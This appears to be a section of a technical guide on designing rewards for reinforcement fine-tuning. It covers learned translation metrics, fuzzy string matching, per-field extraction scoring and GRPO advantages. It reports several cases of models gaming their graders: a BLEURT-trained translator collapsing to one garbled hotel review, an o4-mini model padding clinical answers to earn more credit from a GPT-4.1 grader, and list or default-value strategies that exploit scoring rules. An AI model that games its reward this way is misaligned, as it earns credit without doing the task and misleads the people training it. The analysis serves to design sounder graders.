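| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
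| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

BLEURT scores rose for all four languages, but BLEU scores fell for three of them. Japanese fell by eight BLEU points, which would normally suggest much worse translations. To check whether the translations had got worse, Shu and colleagues had crowd workers compare 50 pairs of translations for each language except Romanian. Three workers judged each pair, and the result was decided by majority vote.

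Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained system won 23% of comparisons on coverage (how much of the source's content the translation kept) and lost 17%. On adequacy (faithfulness to the meaning), it won 24% and lost 22%. Fluency was even. For Japanese alone, it won 22% and lost 20% on coverage, but adequacy was slightly worse than before training, with 26% wins and 29% losses.

The human ratings did not collapse as BLEU did, which is good evidence that the drop in BLEU overstated the damage. They are weaker evidence that the translations improved. The lead on coverage is roughly nine translations in about 150 comparisons, which could easily be chance. A system trained on smoothed BLEU had the same lead over the original in coverage and a larger one in adequacy, 26% against 16%. When workers compared the two trained systems directly, the BLEURT version did slightly better on both.

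Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. Many of the improvements were words closer in meaning to the reference, such as "latest" instead of "modern" where the reference had "recent". But BLEURT sometimes gave odd scores to translations with rare words. In a constructed example, two translations that differed only in a wrong surname got markedly different scores.

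### One sentence that matches every reference

Longer training exposed a much worse fault. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on several metrics in six language directions. The English–German system trained on BLEURT began to translate unrelated sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and obliging staff and then repeats itself.

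This review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Two versions of it, differing by a capital letter, made up more than a third of the system's output on the 3,003-sentence test set, appearing 689 and 386 times. The system's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero.

Yan and colleagues trace the review to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The translation system could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT scored them highly because its training data came partly from the same sources. Another learned metric, BARTScore, measures how probable a language model finds one text given another. A German–English system trained on BARTScore produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!". Some versions of BARTScore also had universal suffixes, which a system could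 add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

These results are consistent with those of Shu and colleagues, who translated only into English. Yan and colleagues also found that BLEURT training remained stable in that direction. The length of training may have mattered too. BLEURT reached its highest score after 5,750 steps in the English–German run but after only 100 in the German–English one. Early in the English–German run, before the collapse, other learned metrics had improved along with BLEURT.

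Yan and colleagues' method can reinforce only translations that the system already produces, and GRPO has the same limit. A universal answer is therefore most dangerous if it resembles something common in the model's earlier training. It would also be hard to unlearn, because once every answer in a group is the same sentence, all the advantages are zero and the grader's scores no longer push the model away from it. A KL penalty, if the service applies one, would still pull the model back.

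A second score can reveal this fault, though it won't detect a missing "not". The customer scores each answer again, using the reference for a different prompt. A sensible answer should score much lower against that reference, whereas the hotel review's score would hardly change.

### BERTScore and combined metrics

BERTScore compares texts word by word. It computes an embedding for every word in its context, finds the most similar word in the other text and averages these best cosines. For an output with word embeddings aᵢ and a reference with word embeddings bⱼ, the precision is

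P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where n is the number of words in the output. Recall does the same for each word of the reference, and F1 combines the two. Because every word needs a match, one hotel review can't score well against all references.

Training on BERTScore was stable in all the language directions that Yan and colleagues tried, but it achieved little. On English–German, BERTScore peaked after 100 steps, when it and BLEU were up by 0.7% and COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, was up by 4.6%. In the University of Maryland's experiments on modern assistants, training on BERTScore lowered the ratings that GPT-4 gave. BERTScore also matches each word to its nearest counterpart, so a wrong drug name would probably be matched to the right one and get credit for being similar.

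Yan and colleagues fixed the English–German run by averaging BLEURT with BERTScore. The repeated sentences disappeared, and COMET scores improved with little loss in BLEU. Averaging BLEURT with COMET also worked, probably because the hotel review that scored well on one metric did not score well on the other. Adding a standard likelihood loss had a similar effect when it made up 40% to 60% of the total. All these comparisons used automatic metrics rather than human ratings, so they show that the collapse stopped but not how good the translations were. Combining metrics can't correct a weakness they share, and most of the scorers above are weak on numbers.

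### Where customers can use such a reward

OpenAI limits its cosine grader to evaluations, and customers can't get around this by rebuilding it as a Python grader. Python graders have no network access, so the embedding model would have to be part of the uploaded code, which must be smaller than 256 kB, far too little for such a model. A customer could compute the references' embeddings beforehand and store them in the training data, but the grader would still need the model to embed each new answer. The available scikit-learn package can compute cosines between lists of word counts, but these also measure only word overlap.

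Microsoft sets the same size limit. Its endpoint grader could in principle run BLEURT or an embedding model, but Microsoft has not published the grader's interface during the private preview. Customers who write their own training loop, as Together AI's do, should be able to use any of these scorers. They also have to find the scorer's faults themselves, so it makes sense to test it before training on it.

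Such a test needs pairs of sentences with similar wording but different meanings, as well as paraphrases that are worded differently. *Sentence Smith* can generate the first kind. It converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph by adding a negation, swapping two roles or replacing a word with its opposite, and then turns it back into text. Two annotators checked 200 of the results, and each found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

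### Separate checks for contradictions and facts

An entailment model, trained on natural language inference data, reads both texts together and predicts whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. This is closer to a grader's task than measuring cosine similarity. But Frias found that the improvement did not carry over to new material. An entailment model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of rewritten instructions but 0.53 on a set written separately, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.71. The accuracy of a formula combining cosine similarity with word overlap, averaged over faithful and altered rewrites, fell from 75% to 53%. Switching to the embedding model that did best in the audit didn't help on either set.

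The second set had only 40 rewrites, so entailment models may work better elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to test any such check on examples written by someone who did not help build it.

On hosted services, the practical way to check entailment is with a score-model grader, since a language model can read both texts and follow specific instructions. But one of OpenAI's sample prompts awards 0.5 to answers that are "somewhat similar in meaning", which could describe a sentence with the wrong dose. Under a safer prompt, the grader would give a 0 if the answer contradicts the reference, if any number or unit differs, or if any person or drug has a different role.

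Numbers are easier to check in code. A Python grader can extract them from the answer and compare them with values the customer stored for each prompt. It should penalize extra numbers as well as missing ones, because otherwise an answer that lists five possible doses would pass. It also has to treat "0.5 g" and "500 mg" as equal, or training will discourage correct answers that use another unit. The grader can check names in a similar way if the customer stores the accepted spellings.

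Negation is harder to check this way. A rule that requires "not" would reject "avoid", and one that accepts either word would also pass "do not avoid". A list of names also can't show who did what to whom. The customer still needs a scorer that evaluates the whole sentence to catch these errors.

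## Near-miss credit from fuzzy string matching

Word overlap measures little in short fields such as invoice numbers, dates, doses and diagnoses, so graders often use fuzzy string matching, which compares characters instead. A wrong answer then gets credit for looking like the correct one. This helps training only if answers that look closer to the correct one also tend to lead the model to it.

### Evidence for graded scores

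OpenAI recommends a smooth score over pass or fail, saying that a score that changes gradually helps show during training which changes matter. The best support for this comes from software repair, where a correct fix can take many forms and the model rarely reproduces the stored fix exactly.

In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to fix bugs reported on GitHub. The reward was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch (its edit to the code) and the patch the developers had adopted. A second run with the same settings instead gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other patch. Both runs also penalized badly formatted edits. Wei and colleagues then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, and told the models which files to change.

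| Training | Correct format | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement, similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The benchmark runs each project's tests, so it measures whether the code works, which neither reward did. The graded score's lead of almost six points is therefore good evidence in its favor, although it comes from only one run with each reward. In the exact-match run, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, so the improvement over the untrained model probably came mostly from learning the format.

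The gain was smaller when *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied a similar reward to a 14-billion-parameter model that already fixed 41.7% of the issues when given the right files. Training with text similarity raised this to 42.6%, and training with a reward from a 72-billion-parameter model that judged how similar the two patches were raised it to 43.0%. When the model was given files found by a search instead, it fixed 38.8% before training, 41.2% after training with text similarity and 42.3% after training with the judge model's reward.

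Partial credit for text similarity suits code patches better than invoice numbers. A patch that resembles the accepted one probably edits the right function, and the next attempt can build on that, whereas an invoice number with one wrong digit belongs to a different invoice. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding similarity in code may discourage fixes that work equally well but look different.

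### How RapidFuzz compares two strings

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. The Levenshtein version allows insertions, deletions and replacements. The basic function in RapidFuzz, called `ratio`, uses the Indel version, which allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character costs 2. For strings a and b at distance d,

ratio = 1 − d / (|a| + |b|)

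where |a| and |b| are the lengths. RapidFuzz multiplies the result by 100, and graders usually divide it by 100 again. Adding an exclamation mark to "this is a test" gives a distance of 1 and a total length of 29, so the ratio is 0.966.

A second function, `token_set_ratio`, ignores word order and repeated words. It splits each text into its distinct words and builds three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the rest of the first text's words, and the shared words plus the rest of the second's. It returns the highest ratio between any two of these strings. If one text contains all the words of the other, two of the strings are identical and the score is 1, no matter how many extra words the longer text has.

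| Reference | Answer | `ratio` | `token_set_ratio` |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV-2026-00417 | INV-2026-00477 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2026-03-14 | 2026-03-15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 mg | 5 mg | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 mg | 0.5 mg | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| hippocampus | amygdala | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| gout | gouty arthritis | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| gout | gout, pseudogout or septic arthritis | 0.20 | 1.00 |

These scores assume that the grader first lowercases the text and replaces punctuation with spaces, as OpenAI's sample graders do. RapidFuzz used to do this by default, but users now have to request it. The dose that is ten times too small gets a perfect score because this step turns "0.5 mg" into "0", "5" and "mg", which include both words of "5 mg".

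The simplest trick, shown in the last row, is to list several diagnoses, which earns full marks if any one of them is right. The rule works in both directions, so a fragment of the reference also scores 1. In the earlier aspirin example, the answer that drops "not" contains only words from the reference and scores 1, while the correct paraphrase scores 0.67.

A third function, `WRatio`, combines the others with weights. The library's code multiplies word-based scores by 0.95. If one text is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the function also searches for the shorter text inside the longer one, and a perfect match there usually scores 0.90.

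### What OpenAI's fuzzy match computes

OpenAI doesn't document which RapidFuzz function its `fuzzy_match` option uses. Its sample Python grader uses `WRatio`, but a tutorial discussed below uses `token_set_ratio`. A customer with access to OpenAI's endpoint for testing graders could test this by submitting "aspirin or warfarin" with the reference "aspirin". A score of 0.54 would point to `ratio`, 0.90 to `WRatio` and 1.00 to `token_set_ratio`.

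The text-similarity grader also has a "pass_threshold" setting, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it affects the training reward. The composite example with a name and an email address suggests that it doesn't. The fuzzy match on the name has a threshold of 0.9, but OpenAI says its output ranges from 0 to 1 and that the grader tolerates some misspellings. If the address is right, the composite score can therefore fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If the threshold turned the name score into a pass or a fail, the composite score could only be 0.5 or 1. The setting probably just labels results for reporting, so a customer who wants a cutoff in the reward should write it into the grader.

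### When the bonus changes the best answer

A fuzzy score amounts to an exact-match reward plus a bonus for wrong answers that look close. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. They considered an agent that moves from state to state and collects rewards along the way. For a move from state s to state s′, a safe bonus has the form

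F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state any value the designer likes and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that makes progress and then turns back has to repay what it gained, so it can't profit from going in circles. Any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume more about the task. In a well-known example, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal received a bonus for progress and learned to ride in loops, collecting the bonus each time.

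For a language model, the state is the text written so far, and every finished answer leads to the same end state. Without discounting, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so a safe bonus adds the same total to every answer to a given prompt. Subtracting the group's average would remove that bonus. A similarity bonus is useful only because it differs between answers, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

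The plain `ratio` still ranks the exact answer highest, since only identical strings score 1. This is enough if the model can work out the answer, but the best policy can change when it has to guess. Suppose one digit of a 14-character invoice number is illegible and all ten digits are equally likely. A guess scores 1 a tenth of the time and 13/14 otherwise, averaging 0.936. Leaving the digit out always scores 26/27, or 0.963. Under exact match, guessing averages 0.1 and leaving the digit out scores 0, so the fuzzy score reverses the ranking. For a number of this length, leaving out a digit scores higher on average unless the model is at least 48% sure of it.

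### Groups without an exact answer

Near misses do most harm when none of the sampled answers is right. The closest wrong answer then gets the highest advantage. Here is an invented group of four for the reference INV-2026-00417, scored with `ratio` and no preprocessing:

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| INV-2026-0417 | 0.96 | +0.80 |
| INV-2026-00477 | 0.93 | +0.71 |
| INV-2025-00983 | 0.71 | +0.16 |
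| not legible | 0.00 | −1.68 |

The last answer is the most useful of the four for a company that pays invoices, because it sends the document to a person. GRPO makes that answer less likely and all three wrong numbers more likely, including one that shares little with the reference beyond the usual format. An exact-match grader would give all four answers 0 and leave the model unchanged.

Having a correct answer in the group helps only a little, because training still reinforces the near misses. If INV-2026-00417 replaces the third answer, it gets an advantage of +0.66, but the two near misses still get +0.57 and +0.49. The one very low score pulls down the average and widens the spread, so the differences among the top three scores have little effect on their advantages. Exact match would give the correct answer +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

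The problem shrinks once the group no longer contains low-scoring answers. In a group with one correct answer, one answer missing a digit and two with a wrong digit, the correct answer gets +1.52, the one missing a digit gets +0.27 and the other two get −0.90 each. Fuzzy credit therefore works reasonably well on prompts the model often gets right, but it trains the model to produce plausible wrong numbers on prompts the model never gets right.

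Hosted graders can't easily avoid giving near-miss credit when every answer in a group is wrong. OpenAI's Python grader, for example, receives one answer at a time and has no access to the others. Customers who write their own training loop could drop groups without an exact answer.

### OpenAI's clinical tutorial

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a rare public account of these graders on the hosted service. It trained o4-mini on 100 descriptions of patients and tested it on another 100. The prompt asked for exactly one phrase, the most likely outcome or phenomenon. The first grader was

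0.85 × `token_set_ratio` + 0.15 × exact match

OpenAI chose fuzzy matching because a correct answer can be worded in several ways. Its example of an answer that deserves partial credit is "gouty arthritis" when the reference answer is "gout". But under the formula that answer scores only 0.36, while a list of three diagnoses that includes "gout" scores 0.85.

The published scores have the same problem. "Gallstone ileus" scored 0.82 against the reference "gall stone ileus", which differs only by a space. An answer that added the word "linear" to a description of a virus scored 0.85, because the extra word did not lower the fuzzy part of the score. "Hypopituitarism", a hormone deficiency, scored 0.48 against the reference "pituitary adenoma", a tumour.

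Before training, o4-mini averaged between 0.57 and 0.59 over three runs on the training questions. OpenAI called this an accuracy of about 0.6 and took it as a strong sign that reinforcement fine-tuning could help. But in the first run, only 16 of the 100 answers matched the reference exactly. Some of the other 84 were correct but worded differently, but because the average also includes credit for shared letters, it doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly.

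Training on this grader failed to raise the reward. OpenAI attributes this to a signal that wasn't rich enough for the model to learn from. The scores varied a lot, so a more specific explanation is that the variation had little to do with medicine. The wrong diagnosis that shares the most letters with the right one changes from case to case, so a model can't learn a general rule from it. The model could also have gamed the grader on any case by listing several diagnoses, which would lose at most the 0.15 given for an exact match. OpenAI doesn't report that the model did this in this run. The prompt asked for a single phrase, so o4-mini may rarely have written a list for training to reinforce.

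The model being trained did pad its answers under the second grader, in which GPT-4.1 scored them against a list of criteria. The grader added 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same disease family and 0.15 for partly overlapping terms. Some scores rose by 20 to 30 percentage points without better clinical accuracy, because the trained model added synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was just "aspirin", for instance, it gave a dose and added nitroglycerin.

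OpenAI attributes the problem to the credit given for similar wording. That credit can explain only part of it, because overlapping terms were worth 0.15 and a padded answer is not an exact match. Any gain above 0.15 must have come partly from the clinical criteria, since an answer that mentions several treatments has more chances to meet them. Replacing string matching with a language model therefore didn't remove the incentive to list things, because the criteria still gave credit for each partial success.

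The third grader, again GPT-4.1, first assigned each answer to one of six levels, from the same concept to unrelated. The level determined 90% of the score and edit distance the other 10%. In one worked example from the instructions, "beta-thalassemia minor", a mostly harmless condition, gets 0.49 when the reference is "beta-thalassemia major", which requires regular transfusions. The string formula would have given it 0.77. The instructions also subtract 0.05 if the answer omits a critical word such as "acute", but another example makes no deduction for "pancreatitis" when the reference is "acute pancreatitis".

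After training with this grader, the average score on the test questions was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini and 0.68 for the larger o3. The same grader produced both the training reward and these scores, and no clinicians checked the answers, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to the grader. OpenAI reports that the average under the first string grader barely rose and that some padding remained. One answer gave the reference, "acute rheumatic fever", and then 11 words about its cause. OpenAI lists this answer among the third grader's results with a score of 0.85, but that score and those listed near it match the string formula exactly, so they seem to come from the first grader.

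### Exact match after normalization

For identifiers, the safest reward is an exact match after the grader removes differences that don't matter, such as capitalization, spaces and hyphens. A Python grader can also convert dates to a single format, provided the customer has decided whether 03/04 means March 4 or April 3.

This solves the "gall stone" problem and gives no credit for a wrong digit, but it brings back groups in which every answer scores zero. Sampling more answers per prompt helps, and so does a short supervised run beforehand to raise the success rate. If the model still never gets a prompt right, it is better for it to learn nothing from that prompt than to learn wrong numbers.

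Numbers need a comparison of values. The next table scores four answers to an invoice total of 1,284.50.

| Answer | `ratio` | Exact text | Within 0.01 | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1284.5 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7,284.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,284.05 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,300 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fuzzy score ranks an answer that is off by 6,000 above the correct amount written in a different format. A numeric tolerance of one cent accepts only the correct amount. With a tolerance of 5%, a model can earn full marks for rounded amounts, so the reward does not encourage reading the last digits. The tolerance should match the error the user would accept, which may be a few per cent for a measured length but is zero for a payment.

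The code that reads the number needs testing as well. If a Python grader raises an error, OpenAI gives the answer a score of 0. Python's `float()` raises an error on "1,284.50" because of the comma, so a grader that doesn't remove commas first would give a correct amount 0 whenever the model wrote it with one.

### Cutoffs and smaller bonuses

A cutoff, which RapidFuzz offers as an option, keeps some of the flexibility of fuzzy matching by changing any score below a set value to 0. But the same cutoff allows more errors in longer strings. One replaced character in a string of length L lowers `ratio` by 1/L, so a cutoff of 0.95 rejects a wrong digit in a 14-character invoice number but accepts one in a 22-character German bank account number (IBAN). It also accepts the invoice number with a missing digit, which scores 0.963. The harmless spelling "gallstone ileus" scores 0.968, so there is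 almost no room for a cutoff that accepts this spelling and rejects the missing digit.

*Nemotron-Cascade* used a much lower cutoff for a different purpose. It set every patch similarity below 0.5 to zero to remove differences among poor patches, which it considered mostly noise. With text similarity, the cutoff raised the share of issues fixed from 42.6% to 42.8% when the model had the right files and from 41.2% to 41.6% when a search supplied them. *Nemotron-Cascade* calls this an improvement, but on 500 issues it is only one or two more fixes per run, which could easily be chance. With the judged similarity, the cutoff lowered both rates slightly. A cutoff of 0.5 would also still give credit to near misses in short fields, which score around 0.9.

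Another option is to give near misses less credit. If the grader multiplies the score of every inexact answer by 0.2, the correct invoice number in the earlier mixed group gets an advantage of +1.70 instead of +0.66, and the advantages of both near misses become negative. In a group without a correct answer, though, the answer with the missing digit would still get +0.80 under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling.

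Rewarding an honest refusal does help in such groups. If "not legible" scores 0.3 and near misses score at most 0.2, training favours the refusal whenever every number in the group is wrong. The reward for refusing has to stay well below the reward for a correct answer, or the model will learn to refuse documents it could have read.

### Long transcriptions

In a long document, edit distance depends mostly on how much text moves or changes. If the task is to transcribe a 3,000-character page, a wrong digit in the total lowers `ratio` by 0.0003. Placing a 200-character caption below a table instead of above it lowers `ratio` by up to 0.067, about 200 times as much, even if both positions are acceptable. When the answers in a group differ in layout, the layout will determine which ones training reinforces.

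Unit tests avoid this. In software, a unit test checks one behaviour of a program, and SWE-bench judges patches by running such tests. For a transcription, the customer could store a list of checks for each page: a certain amount must appear in the total row, one paragraph must come before another, and the page header must not appear in the text. The reward is the share of checks that the answer passes. Each check is strict, so a total that is one digit off earns nothing, but the reward still rises as the transcription improves.

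Someone has to write these checks, and the model can ignore anything the checks don't cover. A check for an amount should specify the row, or an answer that lists many amounts would pass. The checks also need weights that reflect their importance, or correct headings could make up for a wrong total.

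## Guessing common values under per-field credit

Structured extraction turns a document into a record with fixed fields. The model usually writes the record as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, and enters null where the document gives no value. The simplest reward is the share of fields that match the reference record, which extends OpenAI's two-field average for a name and an email address. Even if a field earns credit only for an exact match, a model can score well by ignoring much of the document and entering each field's most common value.

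### A ten-field record

Suppose a clinic extracts ten fields from referral letters. Four are easy, such as the patient's name and date of birth, and the model gets them right 95% of the time. Four are optional, such as a drug allergy or a pacemaker, and each is empty in 90% of letters. The last two are categories, such as urgency, and the most common value of each applies to 70% of letters.

| Fields | Points from guessing the last six | Points from reading them perfectly |
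|---|---|---|
| Four easy | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Four optional | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Two categories | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Total, divided by ten | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A model that always writes null for the optional fields and "routine" for urgency averages 0.88. It never reports an allergy.

Real forms look much like this. The median document in *VAREX* (2026), an extraction benchmark, has 11 fields. *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* (2025) found values for only about 10 to 15% of the items on its forms. The form in Zabolotnii's *LLM StructCore* (2026), for patients with breathing difficulties, has 134 items, of which a typical note fills about 12.

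Defaulting to a common value can cause harm that an accuracy figure doesn't show. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) computed clinical risk scores for 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Treating every undocumented finding as normal put 91.2% of patients in the right category, but it rated 8.5% as less urgent than they were.

### When reading beats guessing

Let p be the share of documents in which an optional field has a value. Always entering null is right in the other 1 − p. A model that reads gets the field right with probability r when there is a value, and invents a value with probability f when there is none. Its accuracy on the field is

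pr + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Subtracting 1 − p shows that reading scores higher only if

pr > (1 − p)f

With p at 0.1 and r at 0.85, f must stay below 0.085/0.9, or about 9.4%. A model that finds 85% of the allergies but invents one in 12% of the other letters would score higher if it never reported an allergy. For a category field, the rule is simply that reading has to be right more than 70% of the time.

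*Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* (2026) reports enough data from an Italian emergency department to check the rule. Only 3.62% of the items had a known value. Llama-3 8B, used without training for the task, got 43% of those right and wrongly filled about 6.2% of the unknown ones, far above the 1.6% limit for f at that r. Always choosing the most common value, which was nearly always "unknown", got a 0.963 share of items correct, against 0.920 for Llama. Macro-F1, which computes F1 separately for each possible value and then averages, reversed the order, with 0.353 for always choosing the most common value and 0.548 for Llama. Reinforcement fine-tuning on the share of correct items would therefore have rewarded Llama with about four more points for switching to this strategy, which would have made it useless for filling in the forms.

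A model beats a blank form only if it fills in more items correctly than it invents. In a test on ten notes, Zabolotnii's simplest baseline filled in 39 items correctly and invented 44, so a blank form would have matched more of the reference. His best English system, tested on 80 notes, made 236 correct entries and 170 false ones, which put it ahead of a blank form by 66 items out of 10,720, or 0.6 percentage points.

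Even a model that reads well will learn to enter null when it is unsure. If it puts the probability that a letter mentions an allergy at c, entering one scores cr on average and null scores 1 − c. With r at 0.85, an entry scores higher on average only when c exceeds 54%. A missed allergy and an invented one probably don't do equal harm, so this threshold may be the wrong one.

### How group comparisons affect the guess

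GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the base rate (how often a value occurs in the data as a whole) doesn't enter any single comparison. Each group pushes towards the right answer for its own letter. Suppose a letter mentions an allergy, and four answers to it differ only in that one reports the allergy and three give null. The answer that reports it gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. If the letter mentions no allergy and one of the four answers invents one, that answer gets −1.73 and the three with null get +0.58 each.

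If a model can tell letters that mention an allergy from letters that don't, training teaches it to report allergies after phrases such as "allergic to penicillin" and to write null elsewhere. The skew only means that it gets nine times as much practice at one as at the other.

If the model can't distinguish letters that list an allergy from letters that don't, perhaps because the allergies are in handwriting it reads badly, training on either kind changes the same general tendency to enter a value. The nine letters in ten without an allergy weaken that tendency, and the tenth strengthens it only if the entry is correct, so the model settles on null.

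Leaving the field blank also becomes hard to reverse. Once the model enters a value in only 1% of answers, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no entry, so they provide no training signal for that field. A model that reads badly early in training may therefore stop entering values before it reads well enough for them to increase its reward. This would be a reason to begin with supervised training, though nobody seems to have tested it for extraction.

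A lucky guess can also get a large advantage. If one answer in a group of 16 is right and the rest are wrong, its advantage is √15, or 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the advantage is the same whether the model reasoned or guessed. OpenAI advises customers to make tasks "guess-proof", for example by splitting classes into subclasses. Splitting "routine" into several kinds of routine referral would lower the reward for always guessing the same value, but it can't help with a field that is empty.

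### Training runs on skewed data

OpenAI warns that a dataset dominated by one label can lead the model to guess that label, and recommends balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight. Its own example is skewed toward "yes", which is the answer to four of the six sample questions about a firm's security policy.

The clearest experiment is on classification, where each document has a single label. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three tasks: predicting from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient would be readmitted (22% were), deciding whether a contract supports a given statement (the rarest of three labels covers 11% of cases), and predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. They first trained the model on reasoning written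 by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning, with or without an equal number of training examples per class.

| Macro-F1 | Readmission | Contracts | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.620 | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| With balanced classes | 0.652 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| Without balancing | 0.586 | 0.857 | 0.823 |

Without balancing, the readmission model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients and ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. The contract data is more skewed, but training on it without balancing did no harm, probably because a contract usually contains the answer, while a discharge summary contains only clues about whether the patient will be readmitted. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy averaged over the classes was 0.83 on contracts (chance is 0.33) but only 0.62 on readmission (chance is 0.5). This fits the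 account above, in which skew does the most damage when the model can't tell the cases apart.

In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to list the findings in chest X-ray reports and mark each as present, absent or uncertain. The reward was 0.7 times the average of precision and recall, plus 0.15 for a valid format. An empty list is a valid format and would have earned 0.15 on every report, so Yu and colleagues gave it zero whenever the reference contained findings.

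The gains were small. For the largest model, F1 on findings marked as present stayed at 84.2 on reports from the source of the training data and rose from 82.3 to 84.6 on reports from another institution. Yu and colleagues didn't test what happens without the rule against empty lists, and the rule doesn't prevent nearly empty ones. If a report has five findings and the model lists only the one it is surest of, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, so their average is 0.6. F1 is the safer choice because the same list would score only 0.33.

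### ToolRL's reward for each part of a tool call

A tool call has much the same structure as a record, because the model has to name a tool and fill in its parameters. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, split the credit for a call into three parts. For a single call, with overlap meaning shared items divided by all distinct items in either set, the points are

name overlap + parameter-name overlap + number of correct values

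The reward function divides the total by the maximum (5 for a call with three parameters) and rescales the result to run from −3 to 3. If the tool and the parameter names are right but one of the three values is wrong, the call gets 4 of 5 points, which becomes 1.8. A correct format adds 1.

Qian and colleagues compared this with stricter versions, using GRPO on 4,000 examples with four answers per prompt. The table gives accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

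| Credit for correctness | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part separately | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Name sets all or nothing, values separately | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| All parameters of a call together | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Everything together | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

Per-field credit did best on all three models, although its lead on Qwen2.5-3B was small. The source of the lead varied by model. On one set of ordinary calls, the 1.5B model scored 76.4% with the strictest reward and 78.0% with the most detailed one. But when no available tool fitted the request, it recognized this only 12.2% of the time with the strictest reward, compared with 56.4% with the most detailed one. With Llama, the two rewards were about equal on unsuitable tools, but on the ordinary calls the most detailed reward scored 74.4% and the strictest 52.0%.

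These results support partial credit in general but provide little evidence about guessing, since the right parameter values presumably depend on each request and no single value dominates. However, ToolRL's formula favors filling in an optional parameter when the model is unsure about it. If the reference has three parameters, leaving one out lowers the points from 5 to 3.67, while adding an invented fourth lowers them only to 4.75. Later work on tool use hasn't settled on one approach. *MATCH* (2026) lists Tool-N1, which rewards only a fully correct outcome, and Tool-Zero, which changes the strictness during training.

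### The remedies applied to the ten fields

This comparison of the usual remedies uses three hypothetical models that differ only in how they fill the optional fields. The guesser always enters null. The careful reader and the eager reader both find 85% of the values, but the careful reader invents a value in 5% of empty fields and the eager reader in 15%, which is over the 9.4% limit. All three models get the easy fields right 95% of the time and guess the categories. The figures below treat the fields as independent and assume that both readers leave a field empty when they miss its value.

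| Score | Guesser | Careful reader | Eager reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fields right | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The same, with each optional field filled in half the letters | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Filled optional fields count nine times | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| F1 over the optional fields of each letter | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| All ten fields right | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Rebalancing the data discourages guessing, because when p is 0.5, reading earns more reward than guessing whenever f is below r. But it also means that inventing values lowers the reward very little. The eager reader scores only 0.02 less than the careful one, yet on the clinic's real letters about 61% of its optional entries would be invented. A model trained on balanced data may keep filling in fields this way when it is put into use, so the validation letters should keep their natural mix.

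Rebalancing four fields at once is also awkward. Only about 100 of 1,000 letters mention an allergy, and repeating them many times may lead the model to memorize them. Even with balanced prompts, the training signal can be unbalanced, because groups whose answers all score the same provide no signal and may fall mostly in one class. Zhou and colleagues found that this imbalance made the model alternate between overpredicting one class and overpredicting the other. They therefore sampled extra prompts for each class and discarded those whose answers were all right or all wrong.

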